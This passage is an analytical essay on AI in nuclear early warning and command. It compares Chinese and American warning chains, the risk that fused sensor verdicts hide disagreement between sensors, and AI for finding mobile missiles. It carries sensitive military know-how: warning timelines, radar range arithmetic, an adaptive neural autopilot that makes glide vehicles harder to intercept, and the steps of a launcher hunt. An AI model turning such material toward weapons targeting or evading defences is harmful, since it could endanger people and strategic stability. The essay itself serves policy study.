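A rocket accelerates a hypersonic glide vehicle to more than five times the speed of sound, and the vehicle then glides through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Satellites may detect the launch, but the launch does not reveal the destination. Stealthy design shortens the warning further. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's reflectivity, so a shape that reflects a ten-thousandth as much energy cuts the range to a tenth.

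Many of these weapons would carry conventional warheads. Saalman emphasizes Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a US effort to develop non-nuclear weapons that could hit targets anywhere in the world within about an hour. She also mentions Chinese concern about the X-37B spaceplane and the X-43A and X-51 hypersonic vehicles. The X-43A and X-51 were research craft that the United States never fielded as weapons, so concern about them mainly reflects what Chinese analysts expect to face in the future.

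China would also find it difficult to answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, because there would be no nuclear explosion to confirm that a nuclear war had begun, and China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. At the Beijing workshop in September 2018, one Chinese expert feared that AI-enabled American forces could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that China might suffer successive attacks and lose its chance to retaliate. In that case, the expert said, China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

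### What AI is supposed to do about it

Most of the AI uses Saalman found in the 904 writings are modest. Engineers wanted AI to diagnose equipment faults, run training simulations and process remote-sensing data. Saalman called these capabilities relatively conservative and considered none of them necessarily destabilising.

Saalman's February 2026 survey gives examples closer to the problem of missed attacks. According to a press report she cites, China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles. If the predictions were accurate, a radar could search the right part of the sky after each turn instead of losing the vehicle. In 2015, the state missile maker CASIC began work on combining data from several radars and on recognising targets with deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses large neural networks.

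Chinese engineers also want AI to help China's own missiles get through. Another of Saalman's 2019 essays covers neural networks in hypersonic glide vehicles. The autopilot of such a vehicle moves its control surfaces according to equations that predict how it will respond. At hypersonic speed, conditions change so quickly that engineers cannot write those equations accurately, so the autopilot needs a correction that it can learn in flight. Several of the Chinese designs use a radial basis function network, which in its standard form estimates the correction as

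f(x) ≈ w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x).

Here x describes the state of the flight, such as speed and angle. Each φ is a bell-shaped function that is large only near one state. The autopilot keeps adjusting the weights w to shrink the gap between predicted and actual motion. The vehicle can then turn more sharply without losing control, which makes it harder to intercept.

Only one of the hundreds of Chinese papers that Saalman surveyed for this essay explicitly focused on better ways to intercept glide vehicles. A decade earlier, Chinese technical articles had focused on countermeasures against them. She concluded that China was moving towards an offensive orientation, regardless of its official doctrine, and that its glide vehicles could well carry nuclear warheads in future.

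The papers support a narrower conclusion, because research on penetrating defences fits a defensive strategy as well as an offensive one. A country that intends only to retaliate still needs missiles that can get through. One group of Chinese researchers wrote about countering the defences around aircraft carriers and command centres, both of which conventional warheads could threaten.

Some of the wording Saalman relies on is also weak evidence. She cites frequent references to "near space" and "global approximation" to argue that the vehicles are more than short- or intermediate-range weapons. Near space is a band of altitude, from roughly 20 to 100 kilometres, and shorter-range glide vehicles fly through it too. In control theory, "global approximation" normally means that a network can approximate a function over its whole range of inputs, which is unrelated to how far a missile can fly.

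### From engineers' papers to China's posture

In *Multidomain Deterrence and Strategic Stability in China* (2022), Saalman examined the idea of "proactive defence" alongside "active defence", China's traditional formula for a defensive strategy that permits offensive operations. She looked for evidence of proactive defence in changes to China's forces: warheads already fitted to missiles, a growing arsenal, possible shifts towards launch on warning, weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles, and advances in machine learning.

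If China put warheads on its missiles or adopted launch on warning, that would be much stronger evidence than a journal article, because either step would change what China could do in the first half-hour of a war. But the evidence that China has taken these steps is still incomplete, and Kristensen and colleagues think nearly all of its warheads remain in storage.

In the 2022 paper, Saalman also saw indications that China's nuclear, space and cyber strategies were converging with those of the United States and Russia, which complicates the contrast from 2018. If China adopts launch on warning, its experts will have more reason to worry about false alarms, as Americans have since the Cold War.

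The 2026 survey covers which weapons contain AI and what the governments of China, India and the United States have declared about it. The Chinese concerns it lists are much broader than missed attacks. Chinese experts wrote that AI could weaken deterrence, speed up arms races, blur responsibility, and lead to nuclear use or misuse. Some also wrote about the importance of human control over nuclear decisions, a subject that Saalman had found almost absent from technical papers in 2019. The difference may partly come from the sources, since the later survey draws more on strategic and academic analysis.

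Much of what the survey reports about Chinese weapons is inference. Its summary lists, under AI, China's integration of precision guidance and manoeuvrability into the DF-26 missile. In the detailed discussion, Saalman writes more cautiously that AI pattern recognition "would" enhance the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She calls the DF-27 missile a prime candidate for AI because a reference guide lists it as carrying a glide vehicle, and writes that the H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". In each case, she identifies a task that AI could improve and infers that China may have used it there. The survey found no comparable discussion of China's JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles.

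The contracts in the survey are firmer evidence but have less to do with nuclear weapons. In November 2020, the branch of the Chinese military then responsible for space and cyber operations reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning" platform from a company called EverSec, meant to warn of cyberattacks, not missiles. Other contracts covered automated modelling for decisions and software for processing text in several languages. Together, the contracts show that the Chinese military buys AI, but not that it has put AI into the chain that would warn the leadership of a nuclear attack.

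### Being seen as well as failing to see

Other accounts of the Chinese debate give more weight to the related fear that the United States could find China's missiles. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng describe this fear in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Saalman summarises. They argue that AI can upset the balance between major powers by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remains possible. American technology for tracking mobile launchers already worries China and Russia, they write, and stealthy uncrewed weapons could make an attack on those launchers less risky.

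Chen and Zhu write that leaders on the losing side face pressure to strike first or build more dangerous weapons, and that the resulting race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI. A defender could instead attack the opponent's sensors, deceive them with decoys or use AI to generate inputs that fool the opponent's recognition software. Chen and Zhu think these measures would better protect retaliatory forces but also make each side's intentions harder to read. Governments could eventually have to choose between attacking prematurely and losing the war.

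China's small nuclear force deters the United States through what Chinese strategists call "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker can never be sure of destroying every missile. In Saalman's 2019 volume, Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, argued that this uncertainty would disappear if AI let the United States learn the routes, launch sites and operating habits of China's mobile missiles. In Li's view, China would then have to put its nuclear weapons on higher alert, and both sides would lean towards striking first.

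Saalman's argument depends on a premise from Li's. For decades China had little ability to detect an incoming missile and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Warning becomes essential only if China doubts that its hidden missiles are still hidden, or if it comes to depend on its silos. Better concealment would therefore reduce the fear of a missed attack even if China's sensors did not improve.

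The largest recent press review of Chinese military writing also mainly concerns the fear that US forces could find China's missiles. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes the review, for which Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. The Chinese researchers warned that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike the missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

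Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, cited in the review, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a forecast of what AI might allow, not a description of an American procedure, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 US commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A president could hardly hear an adequate briefing in 90 seconds. But a Chinese planner who believed the forecast would have reason to want faster warning and a shorter chain of command, even if it never came true.

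Chinese experts may fear that the United States can track China's mobile missiles whether or not it really can, and they disagree about related threats. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 survey of the Chinese debate, reports that they still dispute how far AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces and how well remote sensing works under water. They also debate the vulnerabilities of using AI to process warning data and to generate options for leaders. The survey finds, however, that China's development of early warning towards a launch-on-warning posture strengthens the case for using AI to process the data. Yuan (2026), writing on Chinese perspectives, describes nuclear-armed states as increasingly integrating AI into NC3 as they compete over innovation and its military applications.

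### Chinese authors who expect AI to help

Some Chinese authors think AI could reduce nuclear risk, though several of them also warn that AI could increase it. Chen and Zhu argued in the same 2018 report that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other and must guess at each other's intentions. They thought instability caused by AI could be solved, for example by hardening silos to withstand a first strike. They also thought AI could help verify disarmament.

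Saalman reports that in 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University expected AI to make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. The academic also thought AI could help countries check that others were keeping arms control agreements. Li similarly argued that software able to tell a submarine carrying nuclear missiles from an ordinary attack submarine could keep a navy from sinking a missile submarine by mistake in a conventional war. The same software would also make missile submarines easier to hunt.

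These authors hope that better sensors and software will reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which the threshold rule allows. None of their works described here reports measured results from a warning system. The benefit also depends on who has the technology. Li proposes that the weaker power use AI for concealment, decoys and planning missile routes that avoid satellites, which would help restore the uncertainty that American reconnaissance threatens to remove.

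### Does the evidence support the contrast?

Others have repeated Saalman's claim about the 904 writings in stronger terms. An article from the Jamestown Foundation reports that the writers were "primarily concerned" with finding solutions for false negatives. In her 2019 restatement, however, Saalman used the 904 writings to describe what Chinese engineers wanted AI to do, mostly diagnosis, simulation and data processing. She based her contrast between China and the United States on official and unofficial documents more generally. She did not say how many writers discussed missed attacks and how many discussed false alarms, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

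The Chinese sample is also mostly engineers, while the American worry comes from military analysts and policy writers. Radar engineers commonly fix a tolerable rate of false alarms and then try to detect as many real targets as possible, so a paper about finding faint targets may only reflect the usual way of stating the problem. A sample of American radar papers would probably contain plenty of work on stealthy and hypersonic targets too. Likewise, Chinese work on suppressing false alarms when combining data from several sensors does not refute Saalman, because any usable detector has to control both false alarms and missed targets.

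Engineering papers can still reveal something about policy, particularly in a country that publishes little about its nuclear forces. Saalman points out that state programmes and national laboratories pay for much of this research, which is a sign of official interest. But a university grant is weak evidence of when China's leaders would decide to launch. Technical papers can show that China is trying to make a glide vehicle turn more sharply, but not how its leaders would respond to an alarm that might be false.

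Researchers' findings depend partly on the sources they choose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to study the obstacles that Chinese experts see in adopting military AI. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) examined China's rapid push to use AI in its armed forces, and a related CSET report analysed thousands of the Chinese military's published requests for proposals. The political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel interviewed 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community (The World, 2019). According to The World, such interviews are informative because experts who want stable relations with foreign decision makers have reason to explain publicly how they would approach a crisis.

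| Study | Material | What it can show best |
|---|---|---|
| Saalman, 2018 | 904 Chinese-language writings | What engineers are working on |
| CSET | 59 journal articles, 2020–22 | Which obstacles Chinese experts admit |
| *New York Times* review, described by Stanciuc | More than 100 recent studies, plus interviews | What military researchers fear in print |
| Cunningham and Fravel, described by The World | 24 strategists, plus documents | How strategists explain Chinese policy to outsiders |
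| CSET report related to the article by Bresnick and colleagues | Thousands of requests for proposals, 2023–24 | What the military is trying to buy |

None of these sources directly shows how a Chinese warning officer would treat an ambiguous signal. The procurement requests are the closest evidence of actual military choices, but they do not prove that anyone delivered the software or that it worked.

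Chinese authors may also have borrowed some of their fears from American and European writers. Saalman notes that Western writings inform Chinese academic analysis of AI and nuclear weapons. Li's discussion of nuclear weapons cites seven works, only one of them by a Chinese author. An international volume favours sources its readers can find, so these citations don't prove that Li copied Western views. But when an American analyst reads that Chinese researchers fear an American capability, that fear may come partly from an American article predicting it. The fear can still be sincere and influence what China buys.

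Chinese experts also discuss false alarms, which is the clearest difficulty for the contrast. Li described the Petrov incident, warned that a fully automated command system could start an accidental nuclear war and wanted people to keep ultimate control. According to Saalman, Lu Chuanying, who once headed a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, argues that people would doubt the decisions of opaque AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries jointly warned about mistaking an accident for an attack. They fear that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

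Americans have never ignored the risk of a missed attack, and during the Cold War they accepted frequent false alarms to avoid one. The two countries differ at most in emphasis, and their circumstances could explain much of that difference. The United States can retaliate from submarines even if its warning system fails, and it has a long public record of false alarms to study. China has fewer weapons, most of them assigned to land-based missiles, and a younger warning system.

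A general fear of surprise attack does not determine how warning officers behave on duty. The Soviet leadership of the early 1980s seems to have had that fear, yet Podvig found that its warning officers tended to dismiss ambiguous signals as malfunctions. Chinese strategists could likewise fear missing an attack while their warning officers distrust the equipment and wait for confirmation. The danger Saalman describes would be greatest if China automated those officers' work with systems built on the strategists' assumptions.

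Military doctrine supports her thesis better than the engineering papers do. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for developing China's nuclear forces further. The Jamestown Foundation found very little in it about false alarms, and warns that the emphasis on speed may weaken safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch. A public textbook may leave out precautions that the missile force keeps secret, but this one teaches the force's future commanders to value speed with little discussion of false alarms.

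## How missile warning reaches leaders in Beijing and Washington

China and the United States both use infrared satellites and large ground radars to watch for missile attacks. Computers process the readings, officers judge whether they indicate an attack, and someone calls the leaders who can order a launch. The United States has used both kinds of sensor since the 1970s and has published much about how they work together. China's warning satellites are much newer, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the Pentagon.

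### From a Chinese satellite to a launch order

Cunningham reported in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019) that China's only warning sensors were still radars on its own territory. Its command system's first priority was to keep the top leaders in strict control of alerting and using nuclear weapons, and its second was to survive. Neither priority required anyone to decide within minutes.

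China has since added satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where each one can watch the same part of the Earth continuously. The Department of War assesses in its December 2025 report that China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. Their Chinese name, Tongxun Jishu Shiyan, means "communications technology test", but the department says they likely carry infrared sensors. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

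The satellites see a missile clearly only while its engines burn. After that, China relies on large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The Pentagon judges that these radars detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away and can probably corroborate the satellites' alert. The radars also measure the missile's path, which shows more precisely where it will land.

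The Pentagon gives no time for the radar step, but geometry sets a rough limit. In the earlier calculation, a radar at sea level could first detect a ballistic missile warhead ten minutes before it arrived. The table applies that figure to a 30-minute flight towards a target near the radar.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the missile | Department of War |
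| 3 to 4 | A command centre receives the alert | Department of War |
| about 20 | A radar near the target first sees the warhead | Calculation |
| 30 | The warhead arrives | Round figure |

A Chinese commander who acted on the satellite alert would have about 26 minutes left. One who waited for the radar would have ten minutes for the assessment, the call to the leaders, their decision and the launch. Radars placed far in front of the target would detect the warhead sooner, but China's silo fields lie in the north, the direction from which missiles from the American interior would come, so there is little Chinese territory in front of them for radars. A missile from a submarine in the Pacific could arrive much sooner. A rule that made officers wait for a second sensor would therefore take away much of China's time to respond.

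It is less clear who would assess the warning. Saalman summarises a March 2024 study of Chinese nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. According to the study, joint theatre command posts, the regional headquarters that would run a conventional war, collect, analyse and distribute warning data. The sensors that feed them reportedly include satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars designed to detect stealthy aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. The same officers and software could therefore handle both conventional and nuclear warning, a form of entanglement.

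The Central Military Commission holds authority over China's nuclear weapons and works through a joint operations centre in Beijing. In a nuclear campaign, its orders would most likely bypass the joint headquarters and go straight to the launch units. Cunningham described an automated network that lets top leaders skip levels of command, and thought the weapons probably had technical locks against unauthorised use. The command posts may be underground, on vehicles or in aircraft.

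The people at the top of this chain have changed abruptly. The Department of War reports that two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, have lost their posts in an anti-corruption campaign. China also reportedly detained He Weidong, one of the Commission's two vice-chairmen, in March 2025. A year earlier, He Weidong had complained of poor equipment and of false reports to the Commission's leaders. The department also mentions malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A missile cannot be launched on warning if its silo lid does not open, however fast the alert. Leaders who know that their officers have misreported the state of the force may also hesitate to believe a report of an attack. That hesitation would protect them against a false alarm but delay their response to a real attack.

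### What China can do and what it has decided to do

The Department of War says China is still trying to achieve an early warning counterstrike capability. It judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 and will probably keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade. Besides the sensors and loaded silos, its evidence includes a December 2024 exercise in which Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China.

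The exercise is good evidence that crews can fire several silo missiles quickly, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders would order such a launch before the first incoming warhead exploded. The Pentagon links the exercise to early warning counterstrike because that would require rapid launches, but so would other plans, such as firing a large salvo after an attack to overwhelm missile defences.

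A policy of launching on warning would require sensors, fast missiles, a way for officers to reach the leaders within minutes, and a decision about what evidence is enough to launch. China has not announced such a policy, and it seems to keep nearly all its warheads in storage in peacetime. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China had more than 600 "operational" warheads, but *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) disputed that they were operational in the way American and Russian warheads are.

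If China fitted its warheads to missiles in a crisis, the rule about evidence would matter a great deal, and outsiders know less about that rule than about any other part of the system.

### The argument that China lacks a firm two-sensor rule

Writing for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that China has built the equipment for dual phenomenology, the rule that two different types of sensor must confirm an attack. But they argue that China probably has not adopted the rule, because its doctrine emphasizes speed and its engineers hope to control false alarms with better technology.

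As evidence of China's priorities, they cite the doctrinal texts on rapid response and report that the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy was praised for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. They do not say what the measures were. These could have been, for example, redundant password checks or safeguards against a mistaken launch, and only the removal of safeguards would directly support their argument.

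They also found that Chinese proposals for reducing false alarms are mainly technical. In a 2021 paper, for example, Liu Hongliang and colleagues combined several scans from one sensor to reduce false alarms. Once software has a tentative track, it predicts where the target should appear next and checks a small area, or "gate," around that point. If random noise fell inside the gate on 1 scan in 100, it would do so on three scans in a row only about once in a million. The method works well against random noise but offers little protection against a fault that persists from one scan to the next, because every scan comes from the same sensor.

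Li Wenjie and colleagues, who are connected with the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy, studied how sources of false alarms in space appear to a satellite's infrared sensor (2019) and reviewed ways to suppress such alarms (2020). Richter and Tom infer from such papers that the military would rather fix false alarms with technology than adopt political or regulatory safeguards that could slow a response. But these papers appear in engineering journals, which naturally publish technical proposals and are unlikely to contain a rule about what the leadership must know before it launches.

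The evidence most relevant to machine learning concerns sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Xue Guibin and colleagues, whose military units belong to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang, designed a sensor fusion system to detect ballistic missiles faster and with less human work. In related studies published in 2017 and 2018, Li Changxi, Lin Han and others used a neural network to identify a target from several measured characteristics. Richter and Tom cite analysts, including Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in a 2022 article on military AI, who hope that AI could help warning systems tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

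### How a fused verdict can hide a disagreement

Engineers can fuse the data from two sensors, or they can give each sensor its own software and let an officer compare the two results. Fusion should miss fewer attacks, because two faint signals can be convincing together even if neither would raise an alarm alone.

Suppose the program multiplies the two sensors' likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each reading points to an attack. If the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, a combined ratio of one million makes an attack about 99 per cent likely. Very different pairs of readings can produce that same ratio, so the percentage alone doesn't show how strongly each reading points to an attack.

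| Situation | Satellite's ratio | Radar's ratio | Combined ratio | Fused verdict | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report an attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99% | Confirmed |
| Only the satellite reports one | 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 99% | Not confirmed |

In the bottom row, the radar has detected nothing. Because the radar detects 99 per cent of attacks, this result lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100, which gives the ratio of 0.01. The satellite software's extremely confident reading outweighs the radar result, but a neural network can produce such a reading when an input is unlike anything in its training data. An officer who saw only "99 per cent" could not tell the two situations apart. Dual phenomenology would stop the second alarm, however confident the software was.

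A neural network that fuses raw measurements may not calculate a separate ratio for each sensor. Engineers could recover some of that information by rerunning the network without the satellite data and seeing how far its estimate fell, but this would take time, and officers would have to be in the habit of asking for it. A simpler solution is to display a separate assessment from each sensor beside the fused one.

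Richter and Tom write that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, speeds up detection and keeps working if a sensor fails. This last advantage conflicts with a two-sensor rule, because a program designed to keep producing assessments after losing its radar data will then base them on the satellite alone. Richter and Tom warn that officers under the pressure of an incoming strike might rely on such an assessment instead of waiting for two independent systems to agree.

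### How strong the argument is

Richter and Tom state that it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China has a dual-phenomenology rule, and that research on fusion does not prove it lacks one. They name three kinds of evidence that would count against them:

- signs that fused verdicts only advise officers and are not the basis for using nuclear weapons;
- AI systems that assess each type of sensor separately, which they call "dual algorithms";
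- more discussion among political leaders of false alarms in strategic warning.

Richter and Tom found few of these signs in Chinese journals and debate, though there are some hints of the third. In 2021, a writer in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua University, warned that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom read his warning as indirect criticism of China's own posture. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation.

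The fusion papers are the weakest evidence that China lacks a strict two-sensor rule, since the United States also pursues sensor fusion and keeps such a rule. Chinese doctrine's emphasis on speed is stronger evidence, and the timetable above gives China a practical reason not to wait for radar. The evidence as a whole makes a weak or flexible rule plausible, but it cannot exclude a strict rule that China keeps secret.

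Richter and Tom also see limits to the danger. Many of the weapons that Chinese analysts fear they would fail to detect are cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which have weaker infrared signatures than a rocket's plume. Satellites could seldom confirm a radar detection of one, so a two-sensor rule would be hard to apply. But Chinese papers on detecting these weapons mostly discuss shooting them down. If software mistook a civilian aircraft for a bomber, the likelier result would be the launch of an interceptor, which could still kill people and worsen a crisis.

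The separation is incomplete. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* includes cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, along with ballistic missiles, in "strategic early warning". One Chinese expert argued in the *Global Times* in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead, and that this could force countries to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively.

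### From an American satellite to a launch order

The American warning chain begins with similar sensors but has better geography. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this chain through a hypothetical Russian first strike, but the same sensors and procedures would apply to a Chinese one. Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, and radars in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota provide additional coverage.

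The radar at Clear, Alaska, is about 3,000 km in front of the missile silos in Montana. A warhead passing near it at 6 km per second would take another eight minutes to reach them. On the assumptions used for China, an American radar could therefore confirm the attack about 12 minutes after launch instead of 20. The United States can require confirmation from two sensors more easily than China can because it has territory and allies along the missiles' path. It loses this advantage against attacks from the south, where it has closed its radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021 China tested a system that could approach from the south by sending a glide vehicle partly around the Earth.

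Dual phenomenology allows officers to alert leaders before the radar reports. Hays suggests that an indication from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. Officers then need the radar's confirmation to decide whether they are dealing with an attack. The rule can therefore let leaders start considering a response early without treating a single sensor's report as proof.

Officers hold a series of conferences over secure lines as the evidence grows. In the early ones, they assess the warning data. If the signs of an attack become firmer, they convene a missile attack conference with the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces. The participants confirm the details of the launch and discuss responses. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only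 minutes for missiles from submarines or regional bases.

A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options, or among new ones that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. Hays distinguishes three points at which the United States could respond:

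- after it has confirmed a large attack but before the warheads land, which he calls launch on tactical warning;
- after the first nuclear explosions, which he calls launch under attack;
- after the whole first strike is over, known as riding out the attack.

US officials have also used "launch under attack" for a launch before the first explosion, so the term is ambiguous. American plans contain elements of all three options, and the government deliberately does not reveal which it would favour. The first option corresponds to China's early warning counterstrike. The United States has long been able to launch this way, but a president does not have to, and the submarine force makes waiting less dangerous.

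If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the order into a short encrypted message. They send it by radio and satellite, and use aircraft trailing long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check its codes against sealed copies they hold, and at least two people must act together. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch. If the ground centres stop working, an officer with a staff of about 20 can direct nuclear operations from an airborne command post under classified procedures.

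### Where AI fits into the American modernisation

The Pentagon is replacing much of this equipment while keeping the old systems running. The new warning equipment includes a next generation of infrared satellites and a ground system called FORGE, which should combine the satellites' data better. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that operating, sustaining and modernising all US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years.

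AI work on these systems is at different stages. According to Saalman, AI may already be used in diagnostics for NC3 equipment and for a communications terminal used by nuclear bomber crews. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missiles in cluttered surroundings, and that the Space Force is exploring AI that combines sensor data. The communications satellite system due to replace the current one by the 2030s should be able to accommodate AI later, for example to route messages around jamming.

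In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave senators the most specific official account of the command's plans for AI. He said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to adopt it in the architecture of nuclear systems. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had stated as policy in the 2025 defence act that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Current policy therefore bars AI from deciding on a launch but not from helping to prepare information.

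Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken about AI more generally. The Washington Times (2026) reported his testimony in March that AI, autonomous weapons and new sensors are changing the character of war. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he has also called for protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions and for coordinating autonomous systems with human control. He did not say in either remark whether a machine-learning classifier will help assess missile warnings.

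Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered NC3 systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led some of the Pentagon's early AI projects, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to many such systems, and Cotton's testimony suggests further adoption. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "directly". A program that predicts when an antenna will fail belongs to NC3 in a broad sense, but it does not judge whether an attack is happening. Hays makes a more useful distinction, saying that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

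Hays ranks possible uses of AI by the harm they could do. Diagnostics, maintenance planning and training simulators carry low risk. Software that sorts and prioritises information in command centres carries medium risk, because it changes what leaders see. Threat assessments and launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque or unverified models carry the highest risk. The kind of fused assessment that worries Richter and Tom could carry medium or highest risk, depending on whether officers could inspect and challenge it.

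AI could also influence nuclear decisions through systems outside formal nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many other sensors and networks feed into them or could. He considers the use of AI in these other sensors and networks almost certain. Leaders might then not know that AI had shaped the information they received.

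The SBIRS warning satellites have passed a formal certification for nuclear command, which tests whether equipment will perform exactly as intended even under attack. The Pentagon is now adding many cheaper satellites in several orbits, some of which may contribute to warning without that certification. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to their lower-quality data, and how anyone could guarantee safety once AI helps combine it with other data. The new satellites are entering service faster than officials are answering these questions. More infrared satellites would not satisfy dual phenomenology by themselves, because they all measure heat.

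### What AI could improve

China may have more to gain than the United States from software that filters out nuisance alarms, because its satellites are newer and its operators have had less time to learn the satellites' faults. Governments can also prevent some alarms by announcing test launches in advance. According to the Department of War, China notified the United States and several other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile about 11,000 km into the Pacific in September 2024. China has no regular arrangement to notify the United States of launches, though it has one with Russia for some launches.

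Better software could also help establish who launched a missile, what type it is and where it is going. Satellites can locate a launch fairly directly, but the target is harder to predict while the missile is still climbing. For a missile with a range of 10,000 km, an error of 1 per cent in its estimated speed at the end of powered flight moves the predicted landing point by about 400 km, enough to confuse a target in North Korea with one in north-eastern China. If the United States fired a missile at North Korea, a program that combined satellite and radar data into a more accurate track could show Beijing sooner that China was not the target.

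AI would probably save less time at the start of the chain than its supporters hope. According to the Pentagon, China needs roughly one and a half to two and a half minutes to turn a satellite detection into an alert at a command centre. Even instant processing could save no more than that, and software cannot extend a radar's range over the horizon. Larger savings would have to come from the assessment. Hays argues that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more decision makers, if engineers design and operate AI correctly. To save that time, officers would have to spend less of it comparing the sensors, and such comparisons are how they recognised the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

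## Finding and tracking mobile missiles with AI

China would need fast warning less if it could count on its mobile missiles surviving an attack. A road-mobile missile travels on a launcher, a heavy truck that can also raise and fire it. The truck lacks the concrete protection of a silo, and a nuclear explosion more than two kilometres away could wreck it, so its survival depends on staying hidden. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, even with aircraft flying over the country.

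In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press recall that hunt because they think the task has since become easier. Satellites, drones and ground sensors now collect more kinds of signal, watch for longer and deliver their data sooner. Lieber and Press conclude that governments can no longer assume their hidden forces will survive. Machine learning matters to this argument because the new sensors produce far more data than people could search.

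### The tracking chain

To destroy a launcher on the road, an attacker has to detect it, recognise it, confirm the identification with another sensor, follow it, and send its location to a weapon that can arrive before the launcher has moved too far. The launcher survives if any of these steps fails.

Cameras on satellites produce the clearest pictures, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that these conditions hold about 30 per cent of the time over land. Satellites that cover wide areas also show less detail. The company Planet photographs the whole Earth every day with more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites, at a resolution of 4 metres. A launcher for China's DF-31 missile is about 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so it would appear as a streak four or five pixels long and less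 than one pixel wide. Planet's 21 larger SkySat satellites have a resolution of half a metre, but they pass over a given place only about six times a day.

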